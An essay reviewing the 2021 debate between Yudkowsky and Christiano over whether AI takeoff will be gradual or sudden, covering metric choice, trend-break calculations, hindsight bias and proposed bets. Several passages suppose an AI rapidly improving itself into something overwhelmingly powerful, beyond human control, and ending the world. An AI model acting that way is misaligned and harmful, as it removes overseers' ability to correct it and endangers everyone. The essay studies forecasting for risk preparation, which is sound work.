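# Metric choice and hindsight in arguments that AI progress is smooth

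## The 2021 exchange and the ideas it depends on

People often forecast AI progress by plotting some measure of what AI systems can do against time and, if it has risen steadily, expecting it to keep rising. Many of them conclude that AI will change the world gradually, with each year's systems only somewhat better than the last. How far to trust that inference depends on who plotted the trend, which measure they used, and when they plotted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, argued about this in a chat room in September 2021, and their exchange is still a good introduction to the disagreement.

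Yudkowsky was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, which works on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Ajeya Cotra, who joined the second conversation, was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had written a long forecast of when human-level AI might arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay about the exchange, traces the argument back to a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson took the gradual side against Yudkowsky. Christiano argued for the gradual side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", though he still put the chance of a sudden transition at about one in three.

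On the afternoon of September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running criticism of the essay. Christiano joined a little after ten that evening, and the two talked past midnight. They resumed on September 20 and 21, this time with Cotra. MIRI (2021) published the first transcript on November 22, and the nearly unedited logs became part of the series *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Writers call it "fast" or "slow" depending on how long it lasts, but they disagree about what counts as long. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence about technological change, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output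 doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so it would be growing about six times faster during that four-year interval, and Christiano's "slow" takeoff would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

A continuity claim holds that AI capability, on some measure, will rise without large sudden jumps, but that rise can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The model has no sudden jumps, but Davidson thinks "slow" is the wrong word for it.

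According to MIRI's summary, Christiano believed that the technology for general AI more or less existed already in systems like GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), and that more computing power would raise its impact gradually and predictably over the coming decades. Yudkowsky believed that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, that the discovery would probably come as a surprise, and that the resulting system would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

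On September 21, Christiano and Yudkowsky got closer to the crux by discussing how long an AI system would need, left to itself, to improve itself into something overwhelmingly powerful. Both accepted that a system needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come *more than two years* before. Christiano pictured the required time falling smoothly, by perhaps half each year. At that pace, the two-year system would arrive about thirteen years before the two-hour system, so it would finish improving itself first. Yudkowsky pictured a threshold, below which a system gets nowhere however long it runs and above which it becomes overwhelmingly powerful quickly. He compared it to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the number of neutrons each fission passes on determines whether the chain reaction dies out or runs away.

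Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden affects how people should prepare for it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a gradual takeoff would let people see the change coming, test systems slightly below human level, and involve governments before the stakes become extreme. People who expect one should therefore put relatively more effort into policy. A sudden takeoff would give little warning, so any method for keeping the AI under control would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. People who expect this should put relatively more effort into getting the technical details right in advance.

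A world where AI progresses gradually could still be dangerous. The strategic situation would keep changing and disrupting everyone's plans, and crude systems could do enormous damage before sophisticated ones arrive. Yudkowsky also doubted that warning would help much. He pointed to Covid-19, which arrived in fairly predictable waves while regulators continued to move slowly.

### Drawing a trend and sizing a break

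A claim that progress has been smooth needs a metric, meaning a quantity together with its unit and scale. Even ordinary technologies can be measured in many ways. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists cotton ginned per minute in a perfect laboratory, cotton ginned per worker per day by actual users, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of workers injured, among others. The same invention can look quite different on two metrics. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), nuclear weapons put energy per weight of explosive about seven thousand years ahead of its earlier trend. The group found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though it calls the evidence for that finding weak.

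The scale also affects the shape of the graph. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic one, so a quantity that doubles every two years appears as a steepening curve on a linear scale and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Whoever draws the graph must also choose which systems to include (all of them, only the record-holders, or only those on sale), what period to cover, and what curve to fit to the points.

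The choice of curve alone can determine whether progress looks smooth. AI Impacts compared the *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, with the Royal Navy's largest warships because it lacked long records on ships in general. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship size had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if growth had been hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out a similar ambiguity in world GDP, which could be called continuous because the last 10,000 years fit a single hyperbolic pattern, even though the industrial revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia.

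A trend break is a departure from an earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that arrived at once. AI Impacts calculates it like this:

trend break = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units, had been growing by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the break is 95 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. AI Impacts calls a break of ten to a hundred years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a break "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 contained at least one break of ten years or more. That is roughly an upper bound on how common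 breaks are, because the group sought out technologies that seemed likely to have them.

Two features of this measure are questionable when applied to AI. First, if a field stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost progress in one day, the formula gives a break of zero, no matter how much the jump surprises people at the time. Second, the ten-year threshold is coarse for a technology whose whole takeoff might last three or four years, since even an eight-year jump would fall below it.

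An invented example shows how much the choices can matter. The best parcel-sorting machine handles 100 parcels an hour in 2010, 200 in 2012, 400 in 2014 and 800 in 2016, and a new machine in 2018 handles 6,400.

| Earlier trend | Earlier rate | Worth of the 2018 step | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2010–2016 | about 117 parcels an hour, per year | 48 years | 46 years |
| Straight line, 2014–2016 | 200 parcels an hour, per year | 28 years | 26 years |
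| Exponential, 2010–2016 | one doubling every two years | 6 years | 4 years |

The exponential is obviously the right curve for these data, but the choice is rarely so clear with real data. The result also depends on which machines are counted. If a rival firm had a machine in 2017 that sorted 3,200 parcels an hour but was never put on sale, counting it gives a three-year break in 2017 and leaves the 2018 machine only about five months ahead of trend.

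If there were no surprise and the machines kept doubling in speed every two years, they would reach 1,600 parcels an hour in 2018, 3,200 in 2020 and 6,400 in 2022, with no break in the trend. But a depot with room for only one machine and a conveyor belt carrying 5,000 parcels an hour would need people on every night shift until 2022 to handle the overflow, and none after that. Astral Codex Ten gives a more dramatic example, an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The growth from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while growth at the same rate from 66 to 200 makes society unrecognisable within a year.

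### Elo

For games there is a standard metric called Elo, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers implies how well the stronger should do against the weaker. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, a lead of 200 about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. After each game the ratings move a little, by more when the result was unexpected. Only differences carry meaning, since one could add a thousand points to everybody and change nothing.

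Elo is a logarithmic measure, because every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Suppose a program starts 400 points below a human champion whose strength stays fixed, and gains 200 points a year. Its expected score against the champion rises from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91% over four years. Its rating graph is a straight line, but newspaper reports of who won would show the human ahead, then an even contest, then the machine ahead, with most of the change in the middle two years.

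Progress in chess looks smooth when measured by Elo rating. AI Impacts tracked the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. But Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measures the same thing far above human level, where only a handful of AI systems play one another, and Christiano agreed that ratings in that region are extremely problematic.

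### The Y-axis

About half an hour into the first evening, the discussion turned to measurement because Christiano's argument depended on a rate of progress. He reasoned that human researchers currently improve AI at a certain speed, and that AI systems will contribute more and more to that work, overtaking the humans when they are roughly as fast. He therefore expected AI-driven progress to start near the existing pace, with AI taking about a year to double its impact, then six months, then three. He saw no reason for the first AI-driven doubling to take ten seconds.

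Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure he could translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms. Christiano then asked whether they could at least measure how fast the research community improves its systems by comparing how good AI was in 2021 with how good it was in 2022. Yudkowsky said they obviously could not, and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a rough feeling that AI had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but admitted that if a stern sceptic asked *what* had moved faster, he would not know.

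Christiano proposed several metrics: the computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, the quality of the output or the revenue it earns when spending is held fixed, and, for the board game Go, Elo gained per year. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to have but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano later suggested that the hard part might be combining many tasks into a single measure that anyone cares about, and Yudkowsky partly agreed. A week later, Yudkowsky was still asking how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the number would capture the change in kind that so many users said they had felt.

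Without an agreed measure, no one can show that progress is smooth, as Christiano argues, or that it is sudden. Shortly before midnight, Yudkowsky tentatively proposed using the income earned by Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system. A smooth exponential would support Christiano's view, and a jumpier curve would support his own. But he asked how they would quantify that, and he worried that competition could hold Codex's earnings well below the value it produced. They did not agree on a measure that night.

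This raises three questions. The first is whether AI progress is actually smooth or only looks smooth because of the measures people choose, which is the point of Yudkowsky's charge that they fit trend lines in hindsight. The second follows from Christiano's reply that people should name their quantities in advance, and it is whether the trends continued when forecasters did so. The third is whether, even if the trends did continue, people can use a smooth curve to predict when the abilities that matter will arrive.

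## Yudkowsky's charge that trend lines are fitted in hindsight

Yudkowsky made one of his plainest complaints about hindsight on September 21, while arguing about computer Go in a conversation with Christiano and Cotra. Christiano had described the progress of Go programs in "stones", a unit borrowed from the handicaps that strong players give weak ones. Yudkowsky thought Elo was the obvious metric. When somebody uses a different one, he said, the worry is that they searched the past until they found "a hindsightful metric that made things look predictable again". He was mostly wrong in this case, because Christiano was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, the program they were arguing about, had beaten anyone.

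But Yudkowsky's worry went well beyond Go, and it took several forms over the two conversations. On his account, people who expect smooth progress choose the measure, the curve, and the industries to compare AI with after they know how things turned out. They remember old forecasts as more accurate than they were. And if a technology did arrive suddenly, they can still find some step in its development that was gradual. They needn't be dishonest to do this, because once people know the outcome, the measure that makes it look predictable can seem like the natural choice all along. But if they would have drawn a smooth graph whatever happened, the graph is no evidence that progress is smooth.

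### The measure and the curve

Christiano thought the atomic bomb came closer than almost any other technology to what Yudkowsky expected of AI. Yudkowsky asked, half seriously, whether Christiano wanted to explain that away too. The first nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in destruction per bomb, but Yudkowsky was sure that dividing the destruction by the whole industry's spending would produce some graph on which the bomb looked normal. Christiano partly agreed. He thought nuclear weapons needed a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more before they greatly improved on destruction per dollar. This fits the contrast AI Impacts found between the bomb's energy and its cost-effectiveness. A writer can therefore make the same history look smooth or sudden by choosing which of the two to report.

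One reader of the exchange took this further, using the example of AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind built. The reader was willing to believe that progress was continuous if measured by Elo rating, in Go alone, inside DeepMind's headquarters, over about four of the 54 years people had worked on computer Go. But the reader thought this showed why the smooth view was useless, since a straight line will always roughly fit some measure, group or stretch of time. People outside the company would have experienced the same progress as a single event, on the day AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

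"Always" is probably too strong. A smooth graph is easier to find when someone has more choices to make, and a person who has to use Elo, every public program and the full record has few left.

The choice of curve allows similar freedom. Yudkowsky argued that "trend lines permit anything", imagining that the future went as he predicted and somebody survived anyway. The survivor might draw a hyperbola on some chart, fitted partly to the events of the last three years, and claim that everything had gone according to trend.

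A hyperbola is well suited to this because it can look tame for a long time and then shoot upwards. Take an invented measure that stands at 10 in 2020, 12 in 2022 and 15 in 2024. An exponential growing by about 11% a year passes very close to all three points and reaches about 30 in 2031. The hyperbola

value = 120 ÷ (2032 − year)

passes through all three exactly and reaches 120 in 2031, a level the exponential doesn't reach until 2044. Nobody in 2024 could say with any confidence which curve was right. If the value in 2031 turns out to be 30, an analyst can draw the exponential and report no break. If it turns out to be 120, the same analyst can draw the hyperbola and again report no break. Anyone who had committed to the exponential in 2024 would have to report a jump of more than thirteen years.

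Christiano differs somewhat from the analyst in this example, because his 2018 essay, which he and Yudkowsky had debated a week earlier, already described growth as hyperbolic and continuously accelerating. But many different growth paths fit that description unless he also says roughly when the curve turns upwards.

Yudkowsky recalled a clearer case involving the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict that computing power equal to a human brain's would cost $1,000,000 in 2025, $1,000 in 2035 and $1 in 2045. Yudkowsky asked him whether machine superintelligence might shift the graph. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep the graph on trend.

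### The choice of industries

Christiano expected AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, trains, solar panels, genome sequencing, "or basically anything else". Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out the industries that have them. Christiano denied this, saying that as far as he could tell, people had looked at every example they could find and almost nothing resembled the takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind. Christiano asked for a technology other than nuclear weapons whose impact had been so sudden. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that by then they were an industry.

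AI Impacts deliberately looked for likely jumps in its survey, the opposite of what Yudkowsky suspected people of doing, so his charge doesn't apply to at least this one collection of cases. But more than half of the survey's trends contain breaks, so it doesn't make breaks look rare. Christiano could fairly reply that he was asking about sudden *impact*, and that a jump in a technical measure often has little impact.

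He also had a reason for expecting smoothness that doesn't depend on graphs. He argued that one person can make a big leap in a field where few people work, but that when many people work in it and spend heavily, they quickly take the easy gains and further progress comes in small steps. Another reader objected that this theory depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general was fairly crowded, since it included balloons and airships. Whenever a small group makes a sudden advance, a defender of the theory can say that its approach was an uncrowded field.

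Yudkowsky had made a similar point on the first evening, when he said that many companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team as large as AlphaGo's, with as much computing power, was trying to build the same kind of system. Christiano replied to the reader that in large fields a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. Forecasters would then have two curves to extrapolate and could estimate where they cross. This is a real prediction, and it makes the exact boundary matter less, though it assumes that the new approach is public while still behind.

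Yudkowsky doubted that foresight and money smooth out changes even in financial markets, which have plenty of both. Markets were swinging that week over Evergrande, a troubled Chinese company he had read about several weeks before. He asked why investors would make AI's economic effects arrive early and smoothly if traders with so much at stake react late and wildly. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky said that he had meant the wider swings, and that a 2% move was close to noise.

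### Some step is always continuous

Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky thought this was very often true but irrelevant. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the same reactor was very nearly self-sustaining. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none was a slower plane that already flew. He guaranteed that whatever happens with AI, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one.

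In Yudkowsky's view, the mistake is to infer that an earlier system had a good part of the impact because it had 95% of the technology. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they have nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the environment. Likewise, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

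When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this, Christiano said he had no strong view about how much of the *technology* earlier systems would contain. He claimed that they would be able to do practically the same *things*. For example, he expected slow self-improvement to come years before fast self-improvement. The chimpanzee and Bitcoin examples therefore work against someone who infers impact from a list of ingredients. To counter Christiano's stated view, Yudkowsky needs cases where performance itself jumped, or where a small gain in performance carried a system over some threshold.

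### Moravec's two dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the falling price of computing to forecast AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky said that Moravec had predicted computer chips very well but failed completely as soon as he used the graph to predict anything else, namely human-equivalent AI in 2010 or 2012. Christiano thought the book gave a date of about 2030. Cotra found a graph by Moravec that implied a date of about 2025, but it came from a 1998 article, and Yudkowsky was fairly sure the book had an earlier date.

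Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind needs 10 teraops, or ten trillion operations a second, based on the computing power needed to do the retina's job. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

Both dates lie on the same line. The price falls ten-thousandfold in twenty years, halving about every eighteen months, so 10 teraops would cost $100,000 in about 2020. Getting a date for human-level AI from the trend requires deciding how cheap the computer has to be, and that decision can move the date by twenty years.

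Yudkowsky treated 2010 as Moravec's forecast. If a supercomputer could run a humanlike mind by then, he saw no sense in extending the line for another twenty years as though nothing had happened, and he supposed he had dismissed 2030, the personal-computer date, as foolish when he first read the book. Christiano agreed that the 2030 date seemed irrelevant, but he didn't think Moravec had predicted human-level AI in 2010. Moravec had also written of human equivalence in 40 years and robots with superhuman reasoning in 50, or roughly 2028 and 2038. Cotra thought Moravec had deliberately chosen the cheap computer to allow roughly for the time people would need to experiment with such machines, though critics complained that he hadn't modelled this explicitly.

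Yudkowsky thought this was exactly how people misremember forecasts. An old prediction is ambiguous, somebody later decides which version "would have made sense", and what happened then looks less surprising than it was to the people using the trend at the time.

Christiano and Cotra have the better case about what Moravec predicted, since "40 years" is hard to read as 2010, and Yudkowsky's memory was the least reliable in the dispute. But his criticism of the method holds up. Nothing about the price of computing makes $1,000 the price that matters, and Christiano admitted that the approach doesn't make much sense in itself and gives a sane answer only if one odd assumption cancels out another. Yudkowsky argued that Moravec had left out a second curve, the progress of AI algorithms.

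Christiano still thought that a forecast of around 2030 would make Moravec one of the most accurate people of his time, and that extrapolating trends had worked extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. Moravec's case supports this only weakly, because the date that makes him look accurate depends on the least justified step in his argument.

### The 2008 posts and hindsight bias

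Yudkowsky had been thinking along these lines since his debate with Hanson. His post "Surprised by Brains" (November 23, 2008) considers how an observer who had only ever seen evolution would react to the suggestion that creatures with brains might one day build complex machinery in only a millennium. "Underconstrained Abstractions" followed on December 4. According to *Seq Rerun Underconstrained Abstractions*, a later discussion post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued there that many abstractions probably fit any given data equally well, so people need some other way to choose among them. His example was an economic theory in which growth comes from recombining existing ideas. He accepted that the theory fitted the data but didn't think the data gave much reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

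In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that someone who expected smooth progress a million years ago would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, he said, they would have thought handaxes far inferior to things evolution had produced, such as livers and wasp stings. Christiano replied that brains had been growing unusually fast for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands, so a person extrapolating those trends would have seen that something extraordinary was coming. Cotra asked whether Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano would have looked at some other, less informative trend, and Yudkowsky said that was most of his objection. This is again the problem of choosing the measure, since it is much easier to pick brain size as the thing to plot once one knows what brains went on to do.

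Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that he was trying hard to allow for how unpredictable the future looks beforehand, while others organised the past neatly and expected the future to be the same. Christiano called this a useful perspective but couldn't see how it favoured Yudkowsky's conclusion.

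In a post from November 26, 2008, included in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson discussed psychological research on how people think about the distant future. In the experiments he quoted, people thought more abstractly about things that were further away, and when events were distant in space they relied more on the overall trend and less on local departures from it. Hanson concluded that people rely too much on trends when they think about distant futures. That helps Yudkowsky's case, but Hanson also thought the same bias primes people to see history as a march towards a global conflict with an alien enemy, which resembles Yudkowsky's forecast more than Hanson's.

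### World GDP

Yudkowsky exempted world GDP, the value of everything the world's economies produce, from his suspicions. It was among the smoothest metrics he knew, and he thought people would settle on it without having to search for it, because it adds up more small things than almost any other number. He thought it was smooth because production runs through many stages, each of which can hold back the others, so a leap in one hardly moves the total. If making computing hardware accounted for 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, the total would rise by less than a tenth.

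This is also why Yudkowsky thought people would learn very little about AI from GDP. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations is economically almost worthless, he said, unless someone builds a fenced city for it, and governments that restrict housebuilding will also restrict housebuilding by AI. Having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium doesn't produce 95% of the impact, or even 10%. He therefore expected GDP to stay on trend until an AI could bypass the human economy altogether, at which point the world would end abruptly.

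Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. Companies that make chips, run data centres or organise shipping are regulated much less than builders and hospitals, and Christiano guessed that computing hardware, software and the research behind them would make up 10–20% of GDP by the time AI took over improving AI. Yudkowsky heard a similar objection in a follow-up conversation, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, based on going through the official breakdown of US output by sector. GDP would give some warning if they are right, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be able to tell from GDP until it is too late to matter. Christiano conceded this when he proposed a bet on GDP growth and said that Yudkowsky wouldn't get to win until doom.

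### A charge that fits every outcome

If Yudkowsky can dismiss any smooth graph as chosen in hindsight, no smooth graph can count as evidence against his view. Christiano complained on the first evening that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy things at the end and nothing crazy beforehand, so Christiano couldn't tell what it ruled out. A week later he said Yudkowsky waffled on almost any prediction about the period before the end.

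Yudkowsky more or less accepted this. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days", he said, adding that it was daring enough to claim to know anything about the future. Given two years of data on a trend, he would not necessarily bet that it would break. He expected some trends to break upwards, but he couldn't have said in 2015 that Go would be one of them. When superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, he hadn't disagreed.

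This position is consistent, because a person can show that the evidence for smooth progress is poor without knowing what will happen instead. Yudkowsky's complaint about the 2018 essay was largely of this kind. He objected that the essay treated smoothness as the default and then showed that each argument against smoothness might fail. He pointed out that someone could write the same kind of essay with fast takeoff as the default.

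Discrediting the evidence for smoothness doesn't provide evidence for a jump, but Yudkowsky claimed to have some. Before Christiano joined him on the first evening, he wrote that Hanson's hopes for smooth progress "now stand refuted", and that people who accepted such arguments had been surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He hadn't predicted these events either. He told Christiano that 2015–2020 had gone further in his direction than even he expected, and he counted this as an error of his own. He too chose these three examples after the event, so they deserve the same suspicion as Christiano's solar panels and semiconductors. Christiano thought that if their two ways of thinking agreed about everything before the end, neither could claim the better track record.

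## Christiano's reply that quantities should be named first

Christiano answered the charge of hindsight by offering to bet. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought people who extrapolate trends keep getting surprised, Yudkowsky should be able to say what would surprise them next, or at least bet against Christiano's forecasts. In the September 21 transcript from Christiano and colleagues, he said he would love to make predictions about anything, so that the comparison would be "hindsight-proof in advance". Yudkowsky could pick any quantity or yes-or-no question, and Christiano expected to beat him on it.

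### Why he trusted trends

Christiano's confidence came from his reading of history. To guess whether a prediction was accurate, he would first ask whether it extrapolated a trend and how far ahead it looked. He gave no count of past forecasts to support this impression, but Yudkowsky partly shared it. Yudkowsky had seen people use graphs to predict the boom in solar power, but he thought a forecaster could be right about every curve that was already obvious and still be ruined by one that nobody was plotting.

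Christiano had also denied cherry-picking his examples of smooth progress. In a later transcript from Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman explained why such cases might bear on AI. When thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, their small advances average out unless a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest. Historically, such ideas seem to be rare, in computer science as elsewhere. A sudden leap to general AI would therefore be an unlikely event that also happened to coincide with AI starting to improve itself.

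Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, couldn't see how the sizes of steamships could be evidence about whether a powerful undiscovered algorithm exists. Cotra replied that the comparison assumes only that people try hard to improve both ships and AI. It is a way to estimate how often such efforts produce an innovation far better than what came before.

She added that Christiano expects smooth progress in quantities that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in quantities that almost nobody is working on, such as the height a machine can fly. This partly answers the charge of hindsight, since one can ask beforehand which quantities people are competing to improve. It doesn't settle how many competitors are enough for smooth progress.

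### The measures on offer

Christiano first proposed measuring how much computing power, or compute, a fixed task requires as methods improve. This separates the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. As an example, he gave an OpenAI graph showing that the compute needed to train a program to classify photographs had been halving in a little over a year. He predicted that the compute needed for other tasks would fall by less than half each year, as would the compute needed to build an AI that could improve itself into something overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky, who had doubted that this kind of measure was relevant to anything important, expected better software to matter more and more as general AI approached, and expected this to be partly visible in advance. This was nearly a real disagreement, but Yudkowsky didn't give a rate.

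The quality of output at fixed spending would measure what a buyer gets for the same money. Yudkowsky had already doubted that a number could capture the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In November he added that a percentage fall in prediction error is almost no guide to how far a new language model is ahead of an older one. He would rather know how much more data or compute the older model would need to catch up, which is close to Christiano's first proposal.

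Elo gained per year works well as a measure of progress in games, where every contest has a result. Yudkowsky wanted something like Elo to show where AI stood relative to humans on other tasks, but he thought this would be difficult for programming because Codex did only part of a programmer's job, whereas a chess program plays the whole game.

Yudkowsky then predicted that the time between AI first managing a narrow task and overtaking the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was delighted and asked him to name a field. He suggested measuring how long AI took to go from the level of the top 10,000 chess players to the top ten, or from doing the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer to that of a $500,000 one. Yudkowsky thought this measure sounded very favourable to him. But Christiano also expected AI to make that much progress in years, not the decades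 it had needed in chess and Go, so they would still have had to find a number they disagreed about.

Revenue and wages would show whether anyone outside the laboratory found AI useful. Christiano offered to bet on the economic value of language and coding models after two, five and ten years. Cotra asked whether coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity, and whether good hardware and software researchers would come to earn $20 million a year. Yudkowsky's worry about Codex's earnings applied here too, because even excellent machine translation might earn very little if several firms competed to sell it or Google gave it away.

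That left benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Cotra suggested MATH, a set of competition problems, and Christiano offered to forecast how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky expected benchmark trends to continue, partly because people would work on raising the scores themselves, which would make the scores less accurate measures of the underlying ability. He thought human judges would be harder to fool, but their impressions would also be harder to measure and bet on.

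Some of these objections are good reasons to think a measure is unimportant. But they are separate from the charge that people choose their measures after seeing the results, which doesn't apply when both sides agree on a measure beforehand.

### Why so few bets resulted

In the short term, Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly expected the same things. If Christiano predicted that computer chips would stay on trend for three years, Yudkowsky would too, since he knew nothing special about chips. Yudkowsky imagined somebody collecting data on how long AI takes to go from amateur to professional level and finding that the times were getting shorter. Yudkowsky would say he had predicted this, Christiano would extrapolate the new trend, and they would have nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky later imagined himself protesting, "No that is MY trend".

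Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano might find it easier to bet if neither could look at the graphs. Someone would tell them only the values for, say, 2010 and 2011, and they would forecast from there. This would have tested their general expectations about progress, but only in fields they knew little about.

Christiano thought he could beat the superforecasters on most questions about machine learning, so he was happy for Yudkowsky to adopt their forecasts and bet. Yudkowsky was interested in where Christiano disagreed with the superforecasters, but didn't want to spend effort learning to beat them field by field.

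Because Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which, he wanted something like a portfolio of options. A financial option can pay out a lot if a price moves sharply, and it should be cheap if sharp moves are unlikely. Yudkowsky thought someone who believed the world was orderly should be willing to sell him cheap insurance against a collection of trends breaking upwards. He complained that Christiano would want to charge the market price.

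Cotra didn't see why Christiano should charge less, since he trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky answered that the future should then behave like those markets, where options on wild swings are expensive. Christiano said that markets jump much less often than option prices suggest, apparently because people pay extra for options that pay out in a crash. He offered better-than-market odds on sharp rises.

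Options on shares were a poor substitute for what Yudkowsky wanted, because Christiano's view was about technologies that many people are trying to improve, and nobody was quoting prices for options on AI benchmarks. Christiano said they had a bet if Yudkowsky gave him any way to quantify how much breaks upwards. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano didn't draw up a price list himself.

### Betting against a method

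Cotra tried to get around this by having Yudkowsky bet against a forecasting method instead of a person. The method would take the existing relationship between a model's size and its performance, estimate how large a model people would pay for, and use these to predict its score. Yudkowsky would bet that some scores would be higher than predicted. Because the method would fix the forecast, neither man could claim the other's trend as his own. Later she proposed choosing a set of measures and betting that more than a certain number would rise above their trends within two or three years.

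A basket of benchmarks might suit Yudkowsky because he could bet with Christiano that several will break upwards without having to say which. To take invented numbers, suppose the basket holds twelve benchmarks, and Christiano gives each a 10% chance of breaking upwards while Yudkowsky gives each 25%. If the breaks are independent, the chance of at least three is about 11% on Christiano's numbers and 61% on Yudkowsky's. But the breaks might well not be independent, since a single new technique could lift all twelve scores at once. In that case, they would learn little more from the basket than from one benchmark.

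Yudkowsky agreed with the idea in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms, especially what would count as a break. He also expected any trend that people could turn into a benchmark to continue, at least the next time. Christiano thought it safer to let Yudkowsky bet against Christiano's own view than against the method alone. Christiano would have adjusted the method, for instance to account for scores on hard problems staying flat for a while before they rise.

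Cotra's proposal was still the best available, because it needed only a list of benchmarks, a formula and a threshold, and she thought they could get someone else to do the work. It would have tested whether Christiano was right to trust the trends, but not whether takeoff would be gradual. A win for Christiano would have been weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who expected most of those trends to hold anyway.

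### Signs before the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most deeply about a period when nobody could collect on a bet. In their first published conversation, Yudkowsky mainly expected GDP growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody died within seconds, so a bet on GDP could pay Christiano but never Yudkowsky.

They therefore looked for earlier signs. Yudkowsky said that observers should start to lean slightly towards Christiano if spending on a single general-AI project passed $50 billion. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be about twenty times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano's first suggestions were vaguer. He would worry if AI looked very smart but added little value, or if the AI industry grew slowly.

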